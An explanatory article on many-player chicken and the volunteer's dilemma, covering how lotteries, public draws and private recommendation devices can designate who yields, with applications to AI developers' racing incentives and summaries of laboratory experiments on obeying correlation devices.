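# How to designate who yields in many-player chicken

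## The game in which someone must hold back

Chicken is a two-player game in which each player can yield or press on. Each would rather the other yielded, and both suffer if neither does. In the usual story, two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If one turns aside, the other can cross, but if neither does, they collide. The same structure occurs in larger groups and less dramatic situations. Koh, Kumar and Goh (2024), in *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma*, give the example of countries that share a polluted body of water. All of them benefit if one pays for the cleaning, but each would prefer that another country did.

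With more than two players, the group has to settle which players should yield, not just that somebody should. A designation is any signal, rule or custom that tells all the players who should yield, and a designator is the person or body that issues one. What a designation has to achieve depends on the payoffs, so those come first.

### Two players

Suppose two companies, A and B, develop the same hazardous technology. Each can hold back, accepting a loss to help avert a shared disaster, or race, pressing on and leaving that loss to the other. Only one of them needs to hold back to avert the disaster. Each company gets 10 if the disaster is averted and 0 if it happens, minus 4 if the company holds back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

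| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 6, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 6 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 6 by also holding back. If B races, A gets 6 by holding back and 0 by racing. So each player does best by doing the opposite of the other.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by switching alone. The table contains two. In one, A holds back while B races, and in the other they swap roles. Both equilibria are in pure strategies, meaning that each company makes one choice for certain. Both are also asymmetric, because the companies act differently and get unequal results even though they face identical payoffs.

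Puelma Touzel (2026), in *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, defines chicken by a strict ranking of the four payoffs. Racing against a player who holds back is best, followed by both holding back, then holding back alone, then both racing. The middle two tie in the table above because a second company's restraint does not reduce the first company's sacrifice. Koh and colleagues study a version in which the players who yield share the sacrifice, which here would put 8, 8 in the top left cell and restore the strict ranking. The tie does not affect the two equilibria, which depend only on 10 being more than 6 and 6 being more than 0. The second comparison separates chicken from the prisoner's dilemma, where yielding alone is worse than mutual racing and a player therefore races whatever the other does.

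### Five developers, one of whom must hold back

In the general game, a group of n players escapes disaster if at least k of them hold back. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) analyses this game, building on work by Palfrey and Rosenthal from 1984. The game is many-player chicken when each player prefers that the others hold back but would rather hold back than suffer the disaster. When k = 1, so that one player is enough, it is the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) linked it to the "diffusion of responsibility" that psychologists had described in groups where someone ought to help.

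Now let there be five developers, A to E, with the same payoffs as before: 10 without the disaster, 0 with it, and a cost of 4 for holding back in either case. With k = 1 there are five pure equilibria:

- only A holds back
- only B holds back
- only C holds back
- only D holds back
- only E holds back

Koh and colleagues prove that their cost-sharing version with n players has exactly n pure equilibria, and the same argument applies here. When exactly one developer holds back, switching would cause the disaster and reduce its payoff from 6 to 0. Any of the other four would fall from 10 to 6 by also holding back. No other combination of pure strategies is stable. If nobody holds back, any developer would gain by doing so, and if two or more hold back, any one of them would gain by stopping.

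Each of these five outcomes gives the developers a total of 46, and no other combination gives more. But suppose the developers choose at the same time, without talking, and nothing distinguishes one from another. Any reasoning that leads A to conclude that E should hold back would equally lead E to conclude that A should. Nöldeke and Peña call the missing element "role identification". Without it, they consider only symmetric equilibria, in which every player follows the same strategy. For k = 1, no pure strategy qualifies, because each developer would do better to hold back if all the others race, and to race if all the others hold back.

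That leaves mixed strategies, in which a player chooses at random with fixed odds. Let each developer race with probability q. A developer that holds back gets 6 for certain. A developer that races gets 10 unless the other four all race too, which happens with probability q⁴, so it expects 10(1 − q⁴). A player will only randomise between two choices if they are equally good, which requires

6 = 10(1 − q⁴), so q⁴ = 0.4 and q = 0.4^(1/4) ≈ 0.80.

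All five race with probability q⁵, or about 0.32, so roughly one time in three the group ends up in a disaster that any one member would have been willing to hold back to prevent. Each developer's expected payoff is 6, which it could have guaranteed by holding back. Diekmann made the general point that the mixed equilibrium gives each player no more than the cautious choice does.

This applies even if no developer randomizes deliberately, because small differences in cost, each known only to the developer concerned, would produce much the same uncertainty. The 0.32 is better treated as a benchmark than a forecast, since people in laboratory versions of the game tend to volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts.

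If an even lottery publicly selects one of the five developers to hold back while the rest race, the disaster does not happen. Each developer has a one in five chance of being selected, which would lower its payoff by 4, so before the draw it expects 10 − 4/5 = 9.2. Almost all of the gain over the mixed equilibrium's 6 comes from removing the disaster, and very little from avoiding duplicated effort. In the mixed equilibrium about 1.02 developers hold back on average, nearly the same as under the lottery, but sometimes nobody does and sometimes two or more do.

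The developer named in the draw gets 6, the same as it expected with no designation. But it would much rather another developer had been named, and that preference causes most of the trouble a designator will have.

Adding developers makes an undirected group more dangerous and a designation more valuable. The table repeats the same calculation for other group sizes.

| Developers | Chance that each races | Chance of disaster | Each expects, no designation | Each expects, one named by lottery |
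|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 6 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 6 | 9.6 |

Without a designation, the developers could try "superrationality", an idea Diekmann considered, in which players who know they are alike adopt whatever common policy would be best if all of them followed it. For the five developers, that policy is to hold back with a probability of about 0.47, which cuts the chance of disaster to about 4% and gives each an expected payoff of 7.7. But it is not an equilibrium, as Diekmann pointed out about superrationality generally. A developer that expected the others to follow the policy would get 6 by holding back and could expect 9.2 by racing, so each has a strong reason to abandon it. Even if everybody complied, 7.7 is well short of what a simple draw achieves.

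### When two must hold back

Suppose instead that the disaster happens unless at least two of the five developers hold back. Each of the ten possible pairs gives an equilibrium in which that pair holds back and the other three race. Both members of the pair are pivotal, so either one's payoff would fall from 6 to 0 if they raced. The other three have no reason to hold back because two is already enough.

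With k = 2, there is now an eleventh pure equilibrium, in which everyone races. A developer that held back alone would lose 4 without preventing the disaster, ending with −4 instead of the 0 it would get by racing. Everyone racing is not an equilibrium when k = 1, because any single developer can prevent the disaster and gains by doing so. Nöldeke and Peña show that it is an equilibrium for every threshold above one.

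Developers left to randomise can still avoid disaster, but not reliably. A developer is pivotal if exactly one of the other four holds back. When each holds back with probability p, the chance of being pivotal is 4p(1 − p)³, which must equal 0.4, the cost of holding back as a share of the benefit. The better of the two solutions is p ≈ 0.32. The probability of disaster is then about 0.48, and each developer's expected payoff is about 3.9. If a lottery instead names two developers to hold back and both comply, each developer's expected payoff before the draw is 10 − 4 × 2/5 = 8.4.

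The other solution, p ≈ 0.18, is a tipping point. If the developers expect less restraint than that from one another, each finds that its own would probably be wasted, and the group moves towards universal racing. The better mix can also disappear if holding back becomes slightly more costly. The chance of being pivotal is at most about 0.42 for any p, so at a cost of 4.3 instead of 4, universal racing would be the only symmetric equilibrium. Adding players can have the same effect. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the highest cost at which a group can sustain some restraint by randomising falls as the group grows. At a cost of 4 and a threshold of two, seven developers can still sustain some restraint this way, but eight cannot.

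When k is greater than one, a designation must therefore both pick which players hold back and move the group away from the outcome in which everyone races. The second task requires convincing each named player (one told to hold back) that the other named players will also comply. When k = 1, the designation only has to pick the player, because a named player who believes the others will race needs no further assurance.

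### Stable outcomes, and no way to choose one

The players' problem is selecting one of the good outcomes. Once they have reached one and expect it to continue, it needs no enforcement, because everyone is already doing the best it can. But there are five or ten such outcomes, differing only in who holds back, and identical players have no means of choosing among them. They also disagree about which is best, unlike motorists deciding which side of the road to drive on, because each wants an outcome in which it races. Diekmann concluded that the question of what a rational player should do has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely. Even then, each of five developers would have a reason to propose that somebody else hold back.

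At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies described a predicament with some of these features. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, suggested that "a slightly slower pace" might be good but would require coordination. When the moderator said that everyone should perhaps hope for progress to take longer, Hassabis replied: "I would prefer that." Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* attributes that reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, but the transcripts from the World Economic Forum and in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis. Amodei told the audience that he too would prefer the longer timeline. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, he answered that he could not, because geopolitical adversaries were building the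 same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. In a separate appearance, quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he said. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that by September the heads of the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. The race between such companies may not really be chicken, however, since one firm's stopping does not end the risk in the model that *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses to explain the Davos remarks.

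## Checking that naming someone can work

A designation only settles who holds back if the players really are in a game of chicken, and rivals who share a danger may be in a different game. A designator can check by asking four questions about the payoffs:

1. Would a named developer rather hold back alone than let the disaster happen?
2. Does restraint by a few developers change the risk, or does one remaining racer keep it alive?
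3. How many developers must hold back?
4. Once the named developers hold back, do the others prefer to race?

The running example with k = 1 passes all four checks. In each of its pure equilibria, one developer averts the disaster alone and the other four race. When k is larger, the first check is whether each named developer would comply if it expected the other named developers to do so. Changing the payoffs changes the results of the checks, and the remedy depends on which result has changed.

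### A named developer that would refuse

If the cost of holding back rose from 4 to 12 and everything else stayed the same, a developer that held back alone would end with −2, so it would prefer the disaster. The group would still gain from its restraint, because one developer's loss of 12 would secure 10 for each of the five. Before an even lottery, each would expect 10 − 12/5 = 7.6. All five could therefore sincerely agree to the draw, but the one that lost it would then refuse to hold back. A penalty of more than 2 for racing would change its decision, but an announcement alone would not.

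In a prisoner's dilemma, every player has this reason to refuse, yet all would be better off if all held back. The running example becomes one if the cost returns to 4 and each developer's restraint lowers the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points, from certainty if all five race to zero if none does. Holding back is then worth 2 to a developer and costs it 4. Each gets 6 if all hold back and 0 if all race, but any developer can gain 2 by racing. Naming one of them would achieve little even if it complied, since the other four would leave an 80% chance of disaster. For everyone to get 6, a designator would have to name all five and penalise racing by more than 2.

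Some rivals don't even share an interest in restraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game in which two players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Each player gets 2 in a round when both are unsafe but only 1 when both are safe, an ordering game theorists call deadlock. Mutual safety has the higher total payoff only if the chance of losing everything through constant unsafe play exceeds about 13%. Players who thought the risk was lower would have no reason to want anyone named to yield.

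### How many it takes

Now suppose that one racer is enough to cause the disaster, so k = 5. The developers are then in a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. It has two pure equilibria: all five hold back and get 6 each, or all five race and get 0. Everyone prefers the first, so they have no conflict over who should yield. If two developers were named to yield and the rest raced, those two would lose 4 each and would not prevent the disaster.

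The developers need assurance instead. Each will hold back only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all four others will too. If it judges them independently, it must be about 80% sure of each one. Inspections could provide that confidence, but a lottery could not.

For thresholds between one and four, somebody has to choose the players, and the choice can fail if the designator's estimate of the threshold k is too low or too high. If a designator names two developers where three must hold back, the two lose 4 each and the disaster happens anyway. If it names three where two are enough, each of the three would gain 4 by letting the other two hold back, which reopens the question of who yields. Naming an extra developer can still work if the developers are unsure of k, because a named developer that expects the others to hold back will do the same if it sees more than a 40% chance that its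 restraint is needed.

### Whether the others keep racing

In chicken, the unnamed players race, and the designation spares them a sacrifice that would achieve nothing. If they would also rather hold back, the group hardly needs a designation. In the version where each developer's restraint removes 20 percentage points of risk, suppose avoiding the disaster is worth 30 instead of 10. Each developer then gains 6 by holding back and gives up 4, so it holds back whatever the others do, which makes this a harmony game.

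For two players, or for a larger group with k = 1 in the case of chicken, two comparisons distinguish the games.

| Game | Is restraint worth its cost if the others race? | Is it worth its cost if the others hold back? | What the players need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Yes | No | A choice of who holds back |
| Prisoner's dilemma | No | No | Penalties or rewards |
| Stag hunt | No | Yes | Assurance that all will hold back |
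| Harmony | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

In many-player chicken with a higher threshold k, a player does better by holding back only when exactly k − 1 others hold back. In every version of chicken, restraint by some players has to remove most of the danger, and further restraint has to remove little. Making the disaster worse does not by itself produce that pattern. In the example above, tripling the stakes turned a prisoner's dilemma straight into harmony rather than into chicken.

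### What the models of the AI race imply

Nobody has measured these payoffs for AI developers. The answers come from models and depend heavily on how each model links restraint to risk.

The usual case for racing treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this view and disputes it. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) spell out the condition behind the view for two countries. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, and cooperation becomes more stable when it does not. But they assume that exactly one country is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all important tasks, so restraint in their model can make AGI safer but cannot prevent it.

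*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post from August 2026, models two sides that can each choose whether to build. If neither builds, nothing happens. If at least one builds, the winner gains what the loser loses, unless the winner loses control of its system, which is a disaster for both. The chance of that disaster, p, is the same whether one side races or both do. A side that pauses alone therefore faces the same risk and is sure to lose the race. It does worse than if it had raced, so the game is not chicken at any level of risk.

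Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the disaster. If its rival pauses, however, a side does best to pause too when p is greater than W/(W + D). For a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The post makes a good case that an agreement to pause could be stable, but the agreement has to cover both sides.

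The result assumes that only the first system matters. In a comment, the post's author accepts that the game could become harmony if the loser's system could also cause the disaster. Suppose the two systems fail independently, each with probability p. Pausing alone is then worthwhile once p exceeds W/D, or about 11% in the same example. As p rises, the game moves from prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt to harmony, and is never chicken.

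A similar pattern appears in the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a country's own interest. Two countries each race or pause. Pausing slows a country down but does not take it out of the contest, and only the winner's choice affects safety: a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner that paused has none. For equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that they plot, their formulas give three ranges:

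- If the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and each pauses only if it trusts the other to.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

At the higher uncertainty level, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The game is not chicken in any of the ranges, so designating one of two equal countries to pause and the other to race would not be stable. The model shows that a moratorium can be in a country's interest, but not that one is now. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

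Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (revised in May 2026), is more pessimistic, because the model begins with the race already under way. Each of two players can deploy AGI first or follow, and a failure hurts both equally. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy, each player would lose 500 if it failed, and the winner takes the whole prize. The expected loss from failure is 100 whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading beats following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between those figures the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Doubling the loss from failure raises the upper figure to 262.5 and leaves the lower one unchanged.

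A developer named to yield in this situation would refuse, because it expects its rival to deploy in its place. It would be even more eager to deploy first if it thought it was more careful than its rival. In the same example, a player that believed its rival's system was only 75% safe would deploy first even if there were no prize. Tan expects voluntary pauses to fail and proposes changing the payoffs, either by making the deployer alone pay a liability or by giving the loser a share of the prize. The liability needed to fully correct the incentive is twice the cost of the disaster, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much as collateral. Tan also expects the cancellation to hold with more than two players, but does not fully model that case.

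Tan and the LessWrong post agree that one side's restraint leaves the risk unchanged, but they differ on whether both sides can wait. Tan assumes by default that the rival will deploy, although safety in the model improves with time, so the danger would fall if both sides delayed. If both can still delay, the designator's job is to assure each side that the other will wait. If they can't, only penalties or a smaller prize for winning will help.

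*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the model with the most room for partial restraint. Firms divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for it. Dziuda explained to the policy school UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would also affect firms that had stayed out, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

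Firms in this model can be more or less cautious, so there is no fixed k, and one firm's caution can reduce the risk without ending it. If a firm can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Naming one or a few firms could therefore help by slowing the others, whereas in chicken the others race because the named players have made it safe. The named firm would also need a way to bind itself, since competitive pressure makes it hard for any firm to slow down alone.

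### If only the leader's restraint counts

The strongest objection to naming a few AI developers to yield is that the most advanced one may determine the risk by itself, in which case restraint by the others would not help. The threshold game in the running example assumes instead that restraint by any k developers is enough.

Suppose developer A is far ahead and only its choice affects whether the disaster happens. With the usual payoffs, A holds back because it prefers a payoff of 6 to 0, and the other four race. There is now one equilibrium instead of five. One developer holding back is still enough, but it has to be A, and an even lottery would pick the wrong developer four times in five. If holding back lowered A's payoff by 12, nobody could take its place, and the group would have to penalise A for racing or compensate it for holding back.

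But A's lead may not last. If B would reach the same dangerous level soon after A stopped, both must hold back, and if C would follow, so must C. The designator has to name every developer that could reach that level during the period the restraint is meant to cover. If only A and B could, they face a stag hunt between themselves while the others race. If all five could, k = 5 and everyone must stop. A longer period will usually mean a larger k, even without newcomers. The designator therefore needs a good forecast of each developer's progress more than a fair way to choose among them.

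The formulas of Roussel and colleagues show how much the choice of person can matter. The table gives the chance of catastrophe when two countries are equal and when one has a lead large enough to give it a 95% chance of winning if both race. Technological uncertainty is again at the lower level.

| Who pauses | Equal countries | One country far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 15% |
| Only the one behind | 12.3% (either one) | 14.8% |
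| Only the one ahead | 12.3% (either one) | 2.7% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

A pause by the country far ahead removes most of the risk because that country still wins about 82% of the time, while a pause by the country behind removes almost none. If the winner takes all, the leader would pause without being told to, and its rival would keep racing unless the catastrophe were at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. The reverse, in which the rival pauses and the leader races, is not an equilibrium, so a designation has nothing to select, even though the outcome looks like chicken. This outcome also requires both countries to know who is ahead and by how much. Roussel and colleagues assume that they do, and leave uncertainty about the gap to future work.

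## Naming by lottery or private recommendation

If the developers face many-player chicken, and restraint by any one of them would count equally, a designator can choose who yields by lottery. The even lottery in the running example gave each of the five developers an expected payoff of 9.2. Nothing forced the loser to comply, so the lottery works only if the loser prefers to comply. Game theorists have a precise test for whether players prefer to comply, which also covers devices that give each player a private instruction.

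### Instructions worth obeying

*(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light* (Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with two drivers who approach an intersection on perpendicular roads and cannot see each other. A traffic light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each gets green half the time. The driver with the red light stops because the other will go, and the driver with the green light goes because the other will stop. Both obey the light without a police officer, as long as they attach the same meaning to the colours.

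Robert Aumann introduced the general concept, correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A device draws a combination of choices, one for each player, using odds that everyone knows. Each player learns only its own part. The odds form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from any instruction it might receive, provided the others follow theirs. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria*, write this obedience condition for any number of players as

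Σ p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

Here aᵢ is player i's instruction, a′ᵢ is another choice open to player i, a₋ᵢ is a combination of instructions to everyone else, and uᵢ is player i's payoff. The sum runs over every combination a₋ᵢ, weighted by its probability given player i's own instruction.

In the running example with k = 1, any public lottery over the five pure equilibria passes, whatever its odds, because each outcome it can produce is already stable.

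Players may still ignore a device that passes the test. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, point out that there are always other equilibria in which the players ignore the device. A player who expects the others to ignore it has no reason to follow it. The designator therefore has to set the right odds and also make the players expect one another to obey.

### Public draws and private instructions

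After a public draw, everyone knows who should hold back. With private instructions, a player told to hold back doesn't know whether another player was told the same. Duffy and Feltovich use a game in which this uncertainty is useful:

| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **Player races** | 9, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without a coordinating device, each player in the mixed equilibrium races with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 5.4. A public coin toss between the two pure equilibria raises the expected payoff to 6. Both players would get 7 if both held back, but that outcome is unstable because either could get 9 by racing instead. A device that gives each player a private recommendation can still produce it some of the time.

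Suppose the device tells both players to hold back with probability x. Otherwise it tells one to hold back and the other to race, with even odds on which is which. It never tells both to race. A player told to hold back should then believe that the other is racing with probability (1 − x)/(1 + x) and holding back with probability 2x/(1 + x). Obeying gains 3 if the other races and loses 2 if the other holds back, so the player obeys if

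3(1 − x) ≥ 2 × 2x, which means x ≤ 3/7.

Each player's expected payoff is 7x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + x, which is about 6.43 under the best device that players will obey. With that device, a player told to hold back faces a 40% chance that the other will race, and so is indifferent between obeying and racing.

A larger x makes racing too safe for players to keep obeying. At x = 0.8, each player would expect 6.8 if both obeyed. But a player told to hold back would see an 8/9 chance that the other was also holding back. That player would expect about 6.6 from obeying and 8 from racing, and so would race.

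Private instructions help in this game because the players get more in total when both hold back (14) than when only one does (12). In the running example with k = 1, a second developer's restraint reduces the total from 46 to 42, so a private device cannot improve on the public draw.

Private instructions also require more trust in the designator. A developer named in public can see that it should comply, whatever the odds were. A player with a private instruction must trust the odds, which it cannot check from a single draw. The players must also be unable to revise their choices, since two who saw that both were holding back would each gain 2 by switching. Private instructions therefore work poorly for restraint that rivals can watch for months.

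### How much trust a named player needs

As before, holding back is worth its cost to a developer in the running example if it sees at least a 40% chance of being pivotal. When the designator names exactly k developers and the rest race, a named developer is pivotal only if all the other k − 1 comply. If it thinks that each will do so with probability p, independently of the others, the obedience condition becomes

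p^(k−1) ≥ 4/10.

The table gives the smallest p that satisfies this condition. The last two columns show how often the group would avoid disaster if every named developer complied 75% or 95% of the time.

| Developers needed and named (k) | Trust needed in each of the others | Disaster averted at 75% compliance | Disaster averted at 95% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 75% | 95% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 56% | 90% |
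| 3 | 0.63 | 42% | 86% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 32% | 81% |

Obeying becomes worthwhile at a much lower level of trust than the group needs to be safe. With k = 4, a developer that thinks each of the other three is 75% likely to comply should obey, even though the group would then fail about two times in three.

The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently whether to comply. If the other three would either all comply or all refuse, a 40% chance that they comply is enough.

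The unnamed developers also need some trust in the named one. With k = 1, and assuming the other unnamed developers race, an unnamed developer prefers to race only if it thinks the named one is at least 60% likely to comply. Otherwise, it would rather hold back itself. Since each unnamed developer might make the same calculation, the group could end up back in the original game.

A designator worried about refusals might name one more developer than it needs. But a named developer is then pivotal only if exactly one of the others refuses, which has probability k × p^(k−1) × (1 − p).

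When one more developer is named than needs to yield, a named developer will disobey if it is too confident that the others will comply. If one must yield (k = 1) and two are named, each obeys only if it thinks the other is no more than 60% likely to comply. If two must yield (k = 2) and three are named, each obeys only if it thinks the chance p that each of the others complies is between about 0.28 and 0.72.

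When k = 1, the two named developers are effectively playing two-player chicken, and in its mixed equilibrium both race 16% of the time. The designator does better without the spare if they expect a single named developer to comply more than 84% of the time. Announcing a reserve who must step in after a refusal could be worse still, because the reserve would step in to get 6 rather than 0, so the first developer could refuse and get 10.

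A private device can name a spare developer to yield and still leave those it names with a reason to obey. Suppose it names one developer at random and, with probability s, secretly names a second. A named developer is the only one named with probability (1 − s)/(1 + s), which is at least 40% as long as s is no more than 3/7. The limit is the same in Duffy and Feltovich's game, because a named player there also needs a 40% chance that the other will race. But the arrangement wastes 4 whenever both named developers comply, and it fails if they can find out about each other.

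### Committing before the draw

Players could also commit before they know the result. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, which Hervé Moulin and Jean-Philippe Vial introduced in 1978, each player either commits to whatever the device selects or chooses for itself without seeing the draw. Nobody gains by declining to commit if all the others commit. In the running example with k = 1, a developer that commits expects 9.2. One that declines and races expects 8, because one time in five the device selects it to hold back, and then nobody does.

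This is generally an easier test than ordinary obedience, because a player who declines also gives up the information in its instruction. The tests are equivalent when each player has only two choices, because a player who always races departs from the device only when the instruction would have been to hold back.

Early commitment therefore can't make a lottery work if its loser would refuse to hold back. If a developer loses 12 by holding back, as in an earlier example, each developer expects 7.6 when all five commit, but 8 if it alone declines and races. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would remove the incentive to decline, but somebody would still have to enforce it against the loser.

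*Nash vs. Coarse Correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) tested whether people would commit to such a device. In the main game, which was not chicken, each player had three choices, and the single Nash equilibrium paid both players £3. The device selected with equal odds among that outcome and two unequal ones, each favouring a different player, that paid one player £5 and the other £2. If both players committed, each received about £3.33 on average.

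Despite the prospect of a higher average payoff, both players committed in only 6.5% of 480 pairings, and willingness to commit fell over time. Yet subjects accepted an equivalent gamble when they chose alone. Georgalos and colleagues suggest that doubt about the partner could explain the difference, since committing while the partner declined and played the equilibrium paid only £1.67 on average. Refusals might be rarer in chicken, which has no fallback that is as safe and gives both players the same payoff.

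### Obedience in the laboratory

In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) gave subjects private recommendations in a version of chicken. If everyone obeyed, each player would expect to earn 31.1 points, compared with 20.4 in the mixed equilibrium. Cason and Sharma found subjects reluctant to follow certain recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich thought that conclusion too pessimistic and put the overall obedience rate at roughly 80%.

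Under the device's odds, a player told to hold back could expect 21 points whether they obeyed or raced, so even a slightly higher chance that the partner would hold back made racing better. Cason and Sharma got subjects to play the equilibrium by pairing them with robots that always obeyed. Subjects still played it when other people received the robots' earnings, so a dislike of unequal payoffs or of taking money from a partner could not explain the earlier disobedience. Cason and Sharma concluded that subjects had disobeyed because they were unsure what their partners would do.

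Duffy and Feltovich varied the device itself. Their 192 subjects played the game in the table above for 40 rounds with changing partners, 20 of them with recommendations. Each subject saw one of four devices:

- a coin toss between the two pure equilibria
- a private device that told both players to hold back a third of the time
- a private device that told both to race a fifth of the time, which is an equilibrium but gives each player only 4.8
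- a private device that told both to hold back 80% of the time, which is not an equilibrium

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared a coin toss with a private device that, a third of the time, told both players to hold back. They chose payoffs that made the two devices equally good on average. Each player got 2 if both raced and 14 if both held back; if only one raced, the racer got 17 and the other got 11. For each device, 48 subjects played 20 rounds with changing partners.

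The table shows how often subjects obeyed the device. The last column gives the rates expected if they had ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium.

| Device | Obeyed "hold back" | Obeyed "race" | If ignored (hold back / race) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Feltovich: coin toss | 77.7% | 56.7% | 60% / 40% |
| Duffy and Feltovich: both hold back 1/3 of the time | 73.2% | 73.5% | 60% / 40% |
| Duffy and Feltovich: both race 1/5 of the time | 63.1% | 47.7% | 60% / 40% |
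| Duffy and Feltovich: both hold back 4/5 of the time | 60.8% | 51.1% | 60% / 40% |
| Bone and colleagues: coin toss | 87.7% | 69.2% | 75% / 25% |
| Bone and colleagues: both hold back 1/3 of the time | 75.4% | 65.2% | 75% / 25% |

Duffy and Feltovich's subjects responded most to the two devices that were equilibria and offered better expected payoffs than playing without help. They learned to ignore the device that recommended yielding too often. The device that sometimes recommended that both race had less effect than the two useful ones, although obeying it was in each player's interest if the partner obeyed. Following it brought almost no benefit because so many partners disobeyed, so doubt about whether others will obey can be self-fulfilling.

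The private device should have produced a higher average payoff than the coin toss, 6.33 against 6, but it did not. Subjects averaged 5.44 with the private device, 5.65 with the coin toss and 5.39 with no recommendations, and the differences among the four devices were not statistically significant. Both players raced 14.0% of the time with the private device, 11.3% with the coin toss and 15.9% without recommendations. These results give a designator who mainly wants to avoid disaster no reason to prefer the private device to the coin toss.

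Bone and colleagues give a stronger reason to make the draw public. Subjects told to hold back obeyed significantly more often with the coin toss than with the private device. The coin toss let them infer that their partner had been told to race, so disobeying would lower their payoff by 9 if the partner obeyed, compared with an average of 3 under the private device. Overall obedience rose from 76% in the first ten rounds to 81% in the last ten with the coin toss, and fell from 74% to 69% with the private device.

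When the private device told subjects to hold back, 75.4% did, a share no higher than in the mixed equilibrium without a device. The device influenced behaviour mainly by getting more people to race when told to. The experiment had no treatment without a device, so the comparison is with theory rather than with what these subjects would have done.

In both coin-toss treatments, subjects disobeyed the instruction to race more often than the instruction to hold back. Those errors were safe, because both players held back if the partner obeyed.

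Designing a device that players will obey takes practice. Anufriev and colleagues asked 100 undergraduates to design one for robots that would follow a recommendation only if it served their own interests. The students had five attempts at each game, with feedback after each. In two versions of chicken, only 37% and 54% produced a device the robots would obey on the first attempt, and the most common design told both robots to hold back every time. By the fifth attempt, the figures were 93% and 96%, though only 18% and 30% ever found the best device. A real designator may get fewer attempts. Because the robots were certain to act rationally, the early failures came from designs that asked for more restraint than the incentives could support.

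*On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues, 2022) studied repeated chicken with no device. Pairs stayed together for 50 periods, so each player could learn from the other's behaviour instead of trusting an instruction. In one treatment, subjects did not know their partner's payoffs but could see what they would have earned by choosing differently. In the last 30 periods, exactly one player held back 85% of the time, and both raced only 7% of the time. Most pairs settled on one of the two pure equilibria, with the same player holding back repeatedly.

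When subjects had the same feedback but could also see their partner's past choices and payoffs, both held back 58% of the time and both raced 17% of the time. Experience can thus replace a designator, but these pairs had many chances to recover from a collision, which developers trying to avert a single disaster would not have.

Friedman and colleagues also describe *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2017), in which pairs who wanted to coordinate but preferred different outcomes did better when messages named the actions directly than when the pairs had to work out what the messages meant. A designator should therefore say "hold back" rather than announce a code or a colour.

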